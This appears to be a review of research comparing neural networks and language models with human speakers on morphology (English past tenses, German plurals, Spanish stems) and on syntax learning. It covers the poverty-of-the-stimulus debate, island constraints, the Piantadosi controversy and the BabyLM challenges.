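Real verbs cannot show whether a network generalises as people do, because adults already know their past tenses. Albright and Hayes therefore asked people for the past tenses of 58 invented verbs. For "rife", the regular form was "rifed", and possible irregular forms included "rofe" and "riff".

Kirov and Cotterell measured the rank correlation between how often people gave each form and the probability that their network assigned to it. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner.

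Kirov and Cotterell's figures came from a single trained network, which was unusually close to people. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained ten networks on each of two sets of verbs, changing only the random starting weights. All the networks learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones.

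Part of the trouble was that the networks usually put more than 98% of the probability on one answer. For the invented verb "nold", one of them gave "nolded" 98.7% and "nelt" 1.2%. Because most verbs were like this, tiny differences decided how the forms ranked across verbs. Corkery and colleagues therefore treated each network as one participant in an experiment and combined the answers of 50. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular forms. The combined networks favoured an irregular form for four of the verbs. People did so only for "chind", which they tended to leave unchanged, while the networks turned it into "chound". Albright and Hayes's rule learner fitted the human data better on six of eight measures.

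Stopping the training early improved the match. After 10 rounds instead of 100, the correlations averaged 0.47 and 0.50, but the networks then got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. No adult who knows English does that badly, so a network at this stage is a poor model of an adult speaker.

English speakers mostly hear one past tense per verb, yet they give varied answers to "chind". This weakens the objection that the networks learned to give a single correct answer and then had to match a spread of human answers.

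### Transformers on the same test

Later studies used the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which relates every sound in a word directly to every other. In the comparison by Wiemerslage and colleagues, it came closer to people than the older networks did. Its correlation with people's ratings of the invented past tenses was 0.58 for both regular and irregular forms, compared with 0.50 and 0.49 for the rule learner. So the rule learner's lead in 2019 did not reflect a general limit of networks.

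Networks that were more accurate on real words did not reliably match people more closely on invented ones. Across all the network designs and word classes that Wiemerslage and colleagues tested in English and German, the correlation between the two measures was −0.17, too weak to count as a relationship.

Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, asked whether transformers form the categories "regular" and "irregular". Their networks got at least 93% of 60 unseen regular verbs right, but only between 0% and 22% of 20 unseen irregular ones. They trained some versions to output a label, regular or irregular, before the past tense. When they supplied the correct label for an unseen verb, accuracy on irregular verbs rose sharply, in one version from 10% to 54%. Ma and Gao concluded that the networks had some abstract knowledge of regularity. However, the labels came from the experimenters,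 so the result shows that a network can use the distinction once someone has taught it, but leaves open whether it would draw the distinction unaided.

Their other evidence, which does not depend on labels, uses the distinction between word types, which count each word once, and word tokens, which count every occurrence. Changing the number of irregular types in training affected regular verbs more than irregular ones. Repeating the irregular verbs at the frequency found in real texts mainly affected the irregular verbs themselves. A learner with a rule for regular verbs should behave this way, but the support is weak because the effect of types on regular verbs averaged only 1.2 percentage points.

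Ma and Gao's networks also produced less varied past-tense forms than people did. For every invented verb except "nace", at least one participant produced an irregular form. Two of the networks that matched people best produced only the regular form for 27 and 36 of the 58 verbs.

### A default that is not the commonest form

English makes this dispute hard to settle because its regular past-tense ending is also by far its most common, so a network that merely extended the most common pattern would look as if it had learned a rule. In 1995 Gary Marcus, Pinker and others proposed German plurals as a better test. German has five main ways to form the plural, and none covers most nouns. The ending "-s" is rare, but it appears on surnames, acronyms, shortened words and recent borrowings, which have little in common. Marcus and his colleagues argued that "-s" was the default, which speakers use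 when nothing else fits. A network should fail to learn this, since "-s" is neither frequent nor typical of any group of similar words.

They tested the idea with 24 invented nouns. Half rhymed with real German words, and half, such as "Plaupf", sounded odd. When 48 people rated possible plurals, "-s" scored highest for two of the 12 rhyming nouns and seven of the 12 odd ones. Later experiments did not support this result. Eugen Zaretsky and Benjamin Lange asked 585 people to produce plurals instead of rating them, and found that they used "-s" much less.

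In *Inflecting when there's no majority*, McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) tested 150 German speakers and 25 encoder-decoders on the same nouns. The encoder-decoders had been trained on real nouns.

| Plural ending | Example | Share of German nouns | People, rhyming nouns | People, odd nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, odd nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | Strasse, Strassen | 48% | 25% | 35% | 6% | 3% |
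| -e | Hund, Hunde | 27% | 45% | 45% | 68% | 92% |
| none | Daumen, Daumen | 17% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| -er | Kind, Kinder | 4% | 17% | 7% | 22% | 3% |
| -s | Auto, Autos | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

These results don't fit either side's account well. People used "-s" for only about one odd noun in 16, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is the default. They also used "-(e)n" more for odd nouns than for rhyming ones, so "-s" is not special in that respect. One reason for the earlier result may be that Marcus's participants saw some of the words as family names. German family names always take "-s", so seeing them may have made the ending seem more acceptable on other words.

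The networks, however, behaved as Marcus and his colleagues had predicted. McCurdy and colleagues presented every noun as neuter, and 73% of the real nouns that rhyme with the invented ones take "-e". The networks added this ending to nearly all the invented nouns, and did so most often with the odd ones, for which people shifted towards other endings. The networks had still learned German plurals well enough to get 89% of unseen real nouns right.

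Wiemerslage and colleagues trained a transformer on the same German data, and it also overused "-e". But its second choice was "-(e)n", as it is for people, and its probabilities for forms in "-s" correlated with people's ratings at 0.71.

### Rules or analogies in a language model

All these networks were trained only on lists of word forms, whereas a language model learns word formation as a by-product of predicting text. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, studied how GPT-J, a model whose training text is public, turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

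They trained two simpler programs on the relevant words from GPT-J's training text. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The other stores every example and chooses by analogy, giving more weight to stored words that sound more like the new one. Each program had one version that counted types and another that counted tokens. GPT-J and all four versions then chose between "-ity" and "-ness" for 50 invented adjectives with each adjective ending.

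The two programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for "-able" and "-ish", because an analogy with uniform examples gives the same answer as a rule. Most evidence for rules in language models is ambiguous for the same reason. The programs differed on the variable endings, as the first two columns show.

| | Agreement with GPT-J, "-ive" | Agreement with GPT-J, "-ous" | Agreement with people, "-ive" | Agreement with people, "-ous" |
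|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, types | 66% | 66% | 72% | 56% |
| Rules, tokens | 66% | 61% | 68% | 52% |
| Analogy, types | 62% | 61% | 76% | 64% |
| Analogy, tokens | 69% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| GPT-J | | | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | | | 44% | 40% |

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the token-based analogy works. Most similar adjectives take "-ity", so the rule learner and the type-based analogy both predict "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The token-based analogy gives more weight to frequent words, so it predicts "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

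The evidence for analogy is good for "-ous" but weaker for "-ive", where analogy's lead over the token-based rules was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J's predictions were more confident for frequent nouns than for rare ones, even with the most regular endings. They concluded that it handles no ending by rule, because a rule should work equally well for every word. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the test used nouns from GPT-J's training data, and a system that memorized familiar words but applied a rule to new ones would show the same effect.

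The type-based analogy model best matched the majority choices of 22 native speakers. People seem to go by how many different words follow a pattern, whereas GPT-J is influenced by how often particular words occur. GPT-4, a much stronger model, agreed with people less often than chance on the variable endings. Hofmann and colleagues could not see GPT-4's probabilities and had to prompt it to choose directly, so its scores are not strictly comparable with GPT-J's. Both models are now several generations old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with better English will also form new words more as people do.

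People also find a rare word such as "precancellation" more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognise its parts. GPT-J showed no such effect.

### Spanish stems

The Spanish verb "salir", to leave, has "sales" for "you leave" but "salgo" for "I leave". The stem with "g" also appears throughout the present subjunctive, the forms that follow phrases such as "it is necessary that". Neither sound nor meaning explains why "I leave" and the subjunctive share a stem. About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern, and linguists disagree over whether speakers know it as a pattern or memorise it verb by verb.

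In 2015 Andrew Nevins and his colleagues gave Spanish speakers two forms of an invented verb, such as "llutes" (you) and "lluso" (I), and asked for a missing form, such as the subjunctive. Someone who knew the irregular pattern would use the stem of "lluso" in the subjunctive, but only 33% of answers followed the pattern.

In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2025, revised 2026) gave transformers the same items. The networks used the irregular stem in 43% to 49% of their answers, depending on how many irregular verbs they had trained on, while people preferred the regular stem for every item. Networks trained on the two more realistic mixtures used the irregular stem more often when the invented verb sounded like a real irregular one, an effect that people did not reliably show.

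The word "over-extend" should be read with care, because each item offers two stems and a network that picked one at random would score about 50%. Another study by the same researchers, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), shows how much such a total can leave out. It compared five transformers that differed mainly in how they treated grammatical labels such as "subjunctive". Two gave each label its own place in the sequence, like a letter, and the other three gave all labels the same fixed position.

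When a realistic 10% of the training verbs were irregular, the fixed-position networks found the right stem for 68% to 75% of the forms of unseen real irregular verbs, against 40% and 57% for the two sequence-based networks. On the invented verbs, all five networks scored between 43% and 49% overall. The sequence-based networks scored about 50% on every form, as random choice would. The fixed-position networks used the irregular stem in 79% to 88% of subjunctive forms and in at most 4% of "I" forms. They had apparently learned to give the subjunctive its own stem, a simpler pattern than the Spanish one. People used the irregular stem more often in "I" forms (37%) than in the subjunctive (27% to 29%).

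The human results are uncertain too. The invented verbs use consonant alternations that occur in no real Spanish verb, which may have kept people from applying what they knew. In an Italian experiment on a similar pattern, people chose between two ready-made forms, and about 60% preferred the irregular one.

### No clear winner

Before any of these newer networks appeared, Seidenberg and Plaut concluded that nobody had clearly won but that the ideas behind the 1986 network had spread. There is still no clear winner, because each side has since lost a claim it cared about. Networks can learn the regular past tense from examples, and Pinker and Prince's general doubts about networks that work from sound alone have not held up. But the networks' success with real words has not made them good models of people, as connectionists might have hoped it would.

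The human data also pose a problem for the two-route theory. If people applied one rule to all regular verbs, they should regularise every new verb equally readily, unless it resembles an irregular one. Albright and Hayes predicted that people would more readily regularise new verbs that resemble reliably regular ones, and their participants did. Regular verbs therefore also show effects of similarity, which Pinker and Prince had attributed only to memory.

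The same work supports the second half of the verdict. Corkery and colleagues recall that many linguists dismissed neural networks after 1988, while Seidenberg and Plaut pointed to the spread of statistical learning in research on language. Albright and Hayes's program, for example, states its rules explicitly, as Pinker and Prince wanted, but it learns many overlapping rules and scores each by counting examples.

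Even a network that matched people perfectly might not show how many routes people use to form the past tense. Kirov and Cotterell trained theirs as a single system but could not tell from its behaviour whether it had developed separate internal ways of handling regular and irregular verbs.

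## Language models and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

From the 1960s on, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children know more about grammar than the speech around them could teach them. This poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is the best-known case for inborn knowledge of language. It concerns how words combine into sentences, rather than the English past-tense rule, which even Pinker and Prince did not think was inborn. Researchers can test part of the argument with neural networks, because they can control the text a network is trained on.

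### What a network can test

For any particular rule of grammar, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Children reliably acquire the rule.
2. Nearly everything they hear also fits a different rule, and the sentences that would exclude the alternative are absent or very rare.
3. A learner with no bias towards the correct rule would not reliably acquire it from such speech.
4. Therefore, children are born with a bias towards the correct rule.

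Psychologists can test what children know, and linguists can search transcripts for the decisive sentences. Researchers can test premise 3, the claim about what an unbiased learner would do, by training a network. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir explain that searching transcripts cannot settle this premise, because a learner might use indirect evidence that the searchers overlooked or might treat a handful of decisive sentences as noise.

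In an ideal test, researchers would take a powerful learner with no bias towards the rule, train it on what a child hears, and inspect what it had learned. Current networks don't fully meet any of these conditions. Nobody knows exactly what biases they have, they are mostly trained on written text, and they output word probabilities rather than judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical.

Even an ideal test could not establish nativism by itself. If an unbiased learner fails where children succeed, children have some helpful bias, but it need not be specific to language. Lan and colleagues deliberately leave open whether it is.

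### Which verb moves to the front

To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, English speakers move "will", the auxiliary (helping verb) that goes with the main verb "leave", to the front and say "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Moving the first auxiliary instead would give "Did the man who read the book will leave?" The correct rule depends on structure, because the speaker has to treat "the man who did read the book" as one phrase, while the incorrect rule depends only on word order.

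Most questions fit both the rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front and the rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. "The man will leave" has only one auxiliary, and in "The man will read the book that did win" the main auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results only when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary.

Chomsky thought that yes/no questions fitting the structural rule but not the word-order rule were so rare that a child might never hear one. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found examples in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and, arguably, in speech to children. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that there were still too few to teach the rule reliably. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) reviews this dispute and notes that nearly all naturally occurring yes/no questions fit both rules. It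 also cites a 1987 study in which Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found that children reliably follow the structural rule. A later study found that children occasionally make the word-order error.

### Early learners and their shortcuts

In 2001 John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman trained a recurrent network, which reads words one at a time and keeps a record of earlier ones, to predict the next word. They argued that it had learned which questions were well formed. Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues challenged this in 2008, arguing that a learner can often choose the right question by tracking short sequences of words. For example, "Is the boy who hungry is tall?" contains the pair "who hungry", which hardly ever occurs, so a program that only counts pairs of words could reject the question without representing its structure.

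Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier used a program to compare complete grammars, some built from phrases and some based on word order, weighing how simple each one was against how well it fitted speech to children. The phrase-based grammar scored best. However, as McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) point out in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, both kinds of grammar were available to the program from the start. The result therefore showed that a learner able to represent phrases need not have a built-in preference for them, but it did not explain where that ability comes from. The program also worked with parts of speech rather than actual words.

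### Recurrent networks on ambiguous data

McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained their networks to turn statements into questions, using a vocabulary of 66 words. They withheld from training every question that would distinguish the two rules. Training included statements whose subjects contain a relative clause, such as "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", but only in a task that required copying them unchanged. Without the copying task, a network might have learned that subjects never contain relative clauses.

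The researchers trained 1,200 networks of six designs and then tested them on the withheld questions. They scored only the first word of each question because it shows which auxiliary the network moved. One design usually chose the main auxiliary. All six did so more often when the verbs agreed with their subjects, as in "the walrus does" and "the walruses do", since agreement also depends on structure.

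This looked like evidence that an inborn preference for structure is unnecessary, but the same team's next study weakened it. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) added a second task, changing the past tense into the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", to agree with "zebra", although "yaks" is closer. A network with a general preference for structure should succeed at both tasks.

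The table gives the median results for 100 networks of each kind. GRU and LSTM are two designs that control what information a recurrent network retains, and attention lets the network use information from earlier steps in processing its input.

| Network | Chose the main auxiliary | Made the verb agree with its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
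| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets marking phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree network, correct phrases | 99% | 94% |
| Tree network, incorrect phrases | 5% | 7% |

Most recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order for questions, and all of them learned one for agreement. The results also depended heavily on the starting weights and the order of the examples. For example, simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90% on questions.

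Only the tree network, which combines words phrase by phrase, followed structure in both tasks, and only when the researchers gave it the correct phrases. It learned the word-order rule equally well from examples that required it, so its design did not force this result. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require syntactic structure in the learner, at least when the learner has only text. They added that children might work out the phrases from intonation or meaning, without being born knowing them.

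### The same sentences, a different training objective

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the result depends on what the network has to predict. They trained transformers, which have no built-in tree structure, on the question data from McCoy and colleagues' 2020 study. The 2020 networks were trained only to produce the question, whereas a language model learns to predict every word of both the statement and the question. For "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a language model predicts 21 items, counting punctuation and the instruction to form a question, while the earlier networks had to predict only the last ten.

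The transformers trained on language modelling chose the main auxiliary about 75% of the time on average over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences, and only language modelling gave consistently good results. A recurrent network trained on language modelling also learned the structural rule for questions.

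The networks began to prefer the structural rule long after they had mastered the training examples. Partway through training, one network chose the main auxiliary only 30% of the time. The researchers switched off selected parts of this network and found a smaller network within it that always followed the structural rule and another that never did. They used some of the withheld questions to choose which parts to switch off, which made these smaller networks easier to find. But they found none when they applied the same procedure to untrained networks, so the procedure alone did not create the two rules.

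Ahuja and colleagues suggest that predicting every word favours structure because a grammar of reusable phrases describes whole sentences more economically than a list of word-order rules does, even though "move the first auxiliary" is a simpler rule for questions alone. They tested this on the agreement task using the method of Perfors and her colleagues. Transformers tended to follow structure when the phrase-based grammar gave the better balance of simplicity and fit, but not in a case where the word-order grammar did better.

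These results refute the idea that a network needs built-in trees to prefer the structural rule. They are weaker evidence against premise 3, because the network was trained on 100,000 artificial examples, 24 times each. When Yedetore and colleagues trained networks to predict words in 9.6 million words of real speech to children, the networks preferred questions formed at least partly by word order more than 70% of the time. Training a network to predict every word is therefore not always enough to make it prefer the structural rule, and the difference between the results must lie partly in the data.

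### Islands

A question word can stand far from the place where it would appear in a statement. In "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour", "what" is the object of "devour". Linguists call the question word a filler and the empty place after "devour" a gap. English does not allow "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured", where the gap falls inside the clause "that devoured". In 1967 John Robert Ross named phrases of this kind islands, because a question word can't move out of them.

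English has about a dozen kinds of island, and many other languages have similar ones. Children hear sentences with permitted gaps, but nobody tells them which gaps are forbidden. Yet they are sensitive to some island constraints by age three, according to studies cited in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). Islands have therefore long been a favourite example of knowledge that might be inborn.

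In 2013 Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse proposed a way to learn islands from transcripts of speech to children. Their program lists the phrases on the path between the filler and the gap, splits the list into overlapping groups of three, and multiplies the probabilities of those groups. A path that contains a rare group gets a low score, and the scores broadly matched people's judgements. But the program needs sentences that someone has already divided into phrases, and it also gives low scores to very long grammatical paths.

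In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) measured surprisal in language models that learn from plain text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", "yesterday" reveals a gap after "devoured", and "what" is its filler. In "I know that the lion devoured yesterday", the gap has no filler, so "yesterday" should be more surprising. If its probability is 1/8 in the first sentence and 1/128 in the second, the surprisals are 3 and 7 bits, so the filler makes the gap 4 bits less surprising.

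An ordinary object such as "the gazelle" should also be more surprising after "what" than after "that", because the filler still needs a gap. The sum of the two effects measures how strongly the model connects fillers with gaps, and it should shrink towards zero inside an island. The design compares the same words with and without a filler, so a phrase that is merely long or unusual should not produce the effect.

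Wilcox and colleagues found that recurrent networks and transformers connected fillers with gaps, even across several embedded clauses, and had learned most of the island constraints tested. They concluded that this was evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for filler-gap dependencies.

*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports a test of whether the networks lose the expectation of a gap inside islands simply because they lose track of earlier words when they enter a complicated phrase. The networks still carried some expectations about gender into islands, so the effect was specific to fillers.

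Linguists usually treat two phrases joined by "and" as an island, but speakers accept some exceptions, such as "I know what she looked down and saw". *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) reports that language models show similar gradations, depending on the words. The researchers intervened on the models' internal activity and found that the models used their ordinary mechanism for connecting fillers with gaps in the acceptable cases, and that this mechanism was blocked in the unacceptable ones.

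### When a second gap rescues the first

Lan, Chemla and Katzir accepted that language models handle simple gaps and some islands. They tested two constructions in which a second gap makes an otherwise forbidden gap acceptable.

- Parasitic gaps: "I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy __ soon" is acceptable, but "I know who John's talking to __ is going to annoy you soon" is not.
- Across-the-board gaps: "I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy __ soon" is acceptable, but "I know who John met __ recently and is going to annoy you soon" is not.

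The researchers generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board gaps. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "soon" and "you" (or similar words) after "annoy", and counted a success whenever the grammatical word was more probable, however slightly. GPT-3, a large model from 2020 that OpenAI had since developed further, succeeded on 40.9% of the parasitic gaps and 71.6% of the across-the-board gaps. The best scores among the other six models were 18.1% and 30.1%. Except for GPT-3 on across-the-board gaps, the models usually gave the ungrammatical word the higher probability.

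The direct test may be unfair, because "annoy you" is much more common than "annoy soon". Lan and colleagues therefore also tested whether a filler such as "who" at least shifted the model's preference in the right direction. Suppose a model favours "you" over "soon" by 5 bits after "I know that" but by only 2 bits after "I know who". It fails the direct test because it still prefers the wrong word after "who", but it passes the second test because that preference is weaker.

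GPT-3 and GPT-J, another very large model, did well on the comparison. GPT-2 scored below 80% on both constructions, and the smaller models did much worse. The comparison is the more informative measure because it removes most of the effect of common phrases. It still shows a large gap between the models trained on the most text and those trained on an amount closer to a child's experience.

A poor score might reflect a weak learner, a lack of evidence in the text, or both. To find out which, Lan and colleagues retrained a transformer that had been trained on Wikipedia, using the same text with 200 artificial sentences added. These included simple parasitic and across-the-board gaps, such as "I know who John helped recently and married today". The test sentences were more complicated.

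| Successes | Original Wikipedia text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct test | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, comparison with and without a filler | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board gaps, direct test | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board gaps, comparison with and without a filler | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively inferred that Wikipedia contains too little evidence for these constructions. If so, an unbiased learner would probably also fail to learn them from what children hear, and premise 3 would stand.

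The inference has two weak points. The researchers retrained the model only once, and the added sentences closely resembled the test sentences. Nearly all seem to have begun "I know who John" or "I know that John", and they paired "who" with a missing object and "that" with a present one. A model could improve on the comparison by learning this pairing, without learning anything about islands. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure allows such shortcuts. The experiment also shows that the network needed little direct evidence, only 200 sentences among about 90 million words. Such evidence would help a child only if people actually say sentences like these.

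Larger models have since done better. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of parasitic gaps were nearly perfect in English and agreed well with the expected judgements in Norwegian. Ratings given on request and word probabilities are different measures, so the scores are not directly comparable. But the result makes it hard to argue that language models can't learn this construction at all.

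### Piantadosi and his critics

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi drew a much broader conclusion from the success of language models. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (circulated in 2023, published in 2024), he argues that these models learned grammar without the principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. They learn only by predicting text, yet they produce long, coherent and grammatical passages that appear nowhere in their training data.

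Piantadosi argues that models can learn grammar by predicting the next word because sentences have hidden structure, and a model that infers this structure can predict better. Analyses of trained models have found internal patterns similar to the tree diagrams that linguists draw. Nobody built these patterns in, so he thinks strong claims that grammar is inborn lose their main support. He also holds that the models are themselves theories of language, a separate claim that his critics reject.

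In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), the linguists Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that Piantadosi had ignored the main mystery. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, and most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of their language. The linguists objected that GPT-3 trained on thousands of times as much language as a child hears. Piantadosi expected that methods for training on small amounts of text would inevitably improve, but they considered this too optimistic because the field had mostly advanced by using more text.

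They also denied that the networks are blank slates. Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni had trained several network designs on a few examples that fitted both a structural pattern and a word-order pattern. Transformers and LSTMs with attention learned the structural pattern, while LSTMs without attention learned the word-order pattern. The designs must therefore have different biases, even though nobody wrote grammatical rules into them.

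Kodner and colleagues draw their most general argument from the mathematics of learning. No method can learn every computable pattern from every possible set of examples in a feasible amount of time, so a learner that succeeds quickly must ignore most of the possibilities. Piantadosi had cited a proof that an ideal learner could acquire any computable language, but that learner performs calculations that no computer can carry out. Kodner and colleagues argue that if a model ever learns grammar from as little language as a child hears, it will be because of built-in restrictions, and they ask how these would differ from the inborn grammar that Piantadosi rejects.

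Empiricists can accept that every learner needs biases, as long as the biases are general. The transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained developed a bias toward structure partly because they had to predict every word, a task that could apply to any kind of sequence. Kodner and colleagues are right that a successful network isn't evidence for a blank slate. Whether it is evidence for something like inborn grammar depends on its biases, which are mostly unknown for large models.

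Roni Katzir, one of the linguists who tested parasitic gaps, also replied in 2023, focusing mainly on whether language models resemble speakers. Ziv, Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, restate his case in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), basing it on three differences between models and speakers.

- **Learning.** People reach particular generalisations from little evidence, such as the structural rule for questions. In Katzir's view, nothing in the design of language models explains why they would do the same.
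- **Knowledge and its use.** People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", although it follows the rules of English. The usual explanation is that they know the rules but run out of working memory. A language model has no comparable distinction, so its errors show a lack of knowledge.
- **Correct and likely.** People sometimes say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and still recognise it as a mistake. A language model's probabilities show how likely a sentence is, and may contain no separate record of whether it is correct.

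The experiments on training objectives weaken the first objection, at least for questions. The second applies best to models that answer immediately. Newer models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often correct mistakes when they have more time. The third also limits Katzir's own experiments, which use probability as a substitute for grammaticality. He and his colleagues accept this and use only sentences for which probability and grammaticality should agree.

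Ziv and colleagues also consider a more modest position than Piantadosi's, that language models may be poor theories of people but useful stand-ins for some better theory that also lacks strong linguistic biases. If a language model learns a construction from realistic input, the better theory might too. They accept this reasoning but object that nobody has said what the better theory is, and they think the results so far give such a theory no support.

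### More text than a lifetime

The best results on islands and gaps come from models trained on far more text than any person could read. Lan and colleagues, and later Ziv and colleagues, converted the amount of training text into years of experience by assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day and counting each token (a word or piece of a word) as one word.

| Training text | Approximate number of tokens | Equivalent experience |
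|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| Wikipedia sample | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2's training text | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3's training text | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-J's training text | 402 billion | 36,540 years |
| Text for a small Llama 3.2 model | 9 trillion | 821,250 years |

These figures are rough. Kodner and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 300 billion tokens, which would be about 27,000 years of a child's language input. But no plausible correction would bring the largest models' training data close to the amount of language a person receives in childhood.

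GPT-4's correct ratings of parasitic gaps show that a network can learn them from a vast amount of text. Premise 3 is about learning from what a child hears, so this result does not refute it. GPT-2's failure after the equivalent of 730 years of reading is hard to attribute to lack of exposure, so it is stronger evidence than the same failure in a small model.

Language models and children learn from different kinds of language, as well as different amounts. Sentences in Wikipedia average 25 words, while those in the transcripts of speech to children average five, so written text probably contains many more of the embedded clauses that reveal structure. But children also hear intonation and can see what people are talking about. A network that learned the structural rule from a few years of ordinary speech would be much stronger evidence against premise 3 than any of the large models.

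## Models trained on a child's amount of language

Since 2023, many researchers have tested the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument with networks trained on roughly as much language as a child receives. The results depend partly on how much language that is.

### Counting the words

By the age of five, a child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words, or about 3,300 to 33,000 a day. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* draws on three sources for this range. A 1992 study of American families by Betty Hart and Todd Risley gives 15 to 55 million, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues' all-day recordings give 10 to 35 million, and Michael Frank's 2023 estimate covers the full range.

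Estimates of how much language children hear depend on how much their families talk and on what researchers count. Besides being spoken to, children overhear adults, watch television and listen to stories. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, adults seldom speak directly to young children. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon add that a child may learn less from a word on television than from the same word spoken by a parent who is pointing at something.

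### The BabyLM challenges

BabyLM is an annual contest to train the best possible language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A child probably hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The organisers supply a collection of texts, 29% of which comes from transcripts of conversations with children. The rest is adult dialogue, film subtitles, children's books and Wikipedia articles in simple English. Entrants may use other texts, and the 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller track used no speech to children.

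At first, entrants to the BabyLM challenge could train on the same text as often as they liked. The organisers argued that people also return to language they remember. Since 2025 they have capped the total number of words a model sees in training, including repeats, at a billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, which usually allows ten passes through the text. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues call hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes give a network an advantage, since a child hears each sentence once.

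The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 minimal pairs, each a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differs in a single respect. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual people choose the sentence labeled grammatical about 90% of the time. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

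GPT-BERT learns partly by using the text on both sides of a hidden word to fill it in, whereas a listener has to interpret a sentence before it ends. A network with the older GPT-2 design, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after training on 100 million words. Models that use the text on both sides also took the top two places in a separate contest for Chinese-language models, according to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026).

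*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports two scores for each model entered. One is the average of its results on language tasks, including BLiMP. The other measures how closely the model matches human data, such as how long readers spend on each word and the age at which children learn it.

| Third challenge, 2025 | Best challenge entry, language tasks | Best GPT-BERT or GPT-2 baseline, language tasks | Best challenge entry, resemblance to people | Best GPT-BERT or GPT-2 baseline, resemblance to people |
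|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |

No challenge entry in the larger track beat the previous year's winning design. In the smaller track, a network that divides its work among specialised parts matched people much more closely, largely because of its score on the ages at which children learn words. Agreement with people on the past tenses of invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words of training, then began to rise.

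The fourth challenge, in 2026, added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the challenge's tests still include BLiMP, reading times and the age at which children learn words.

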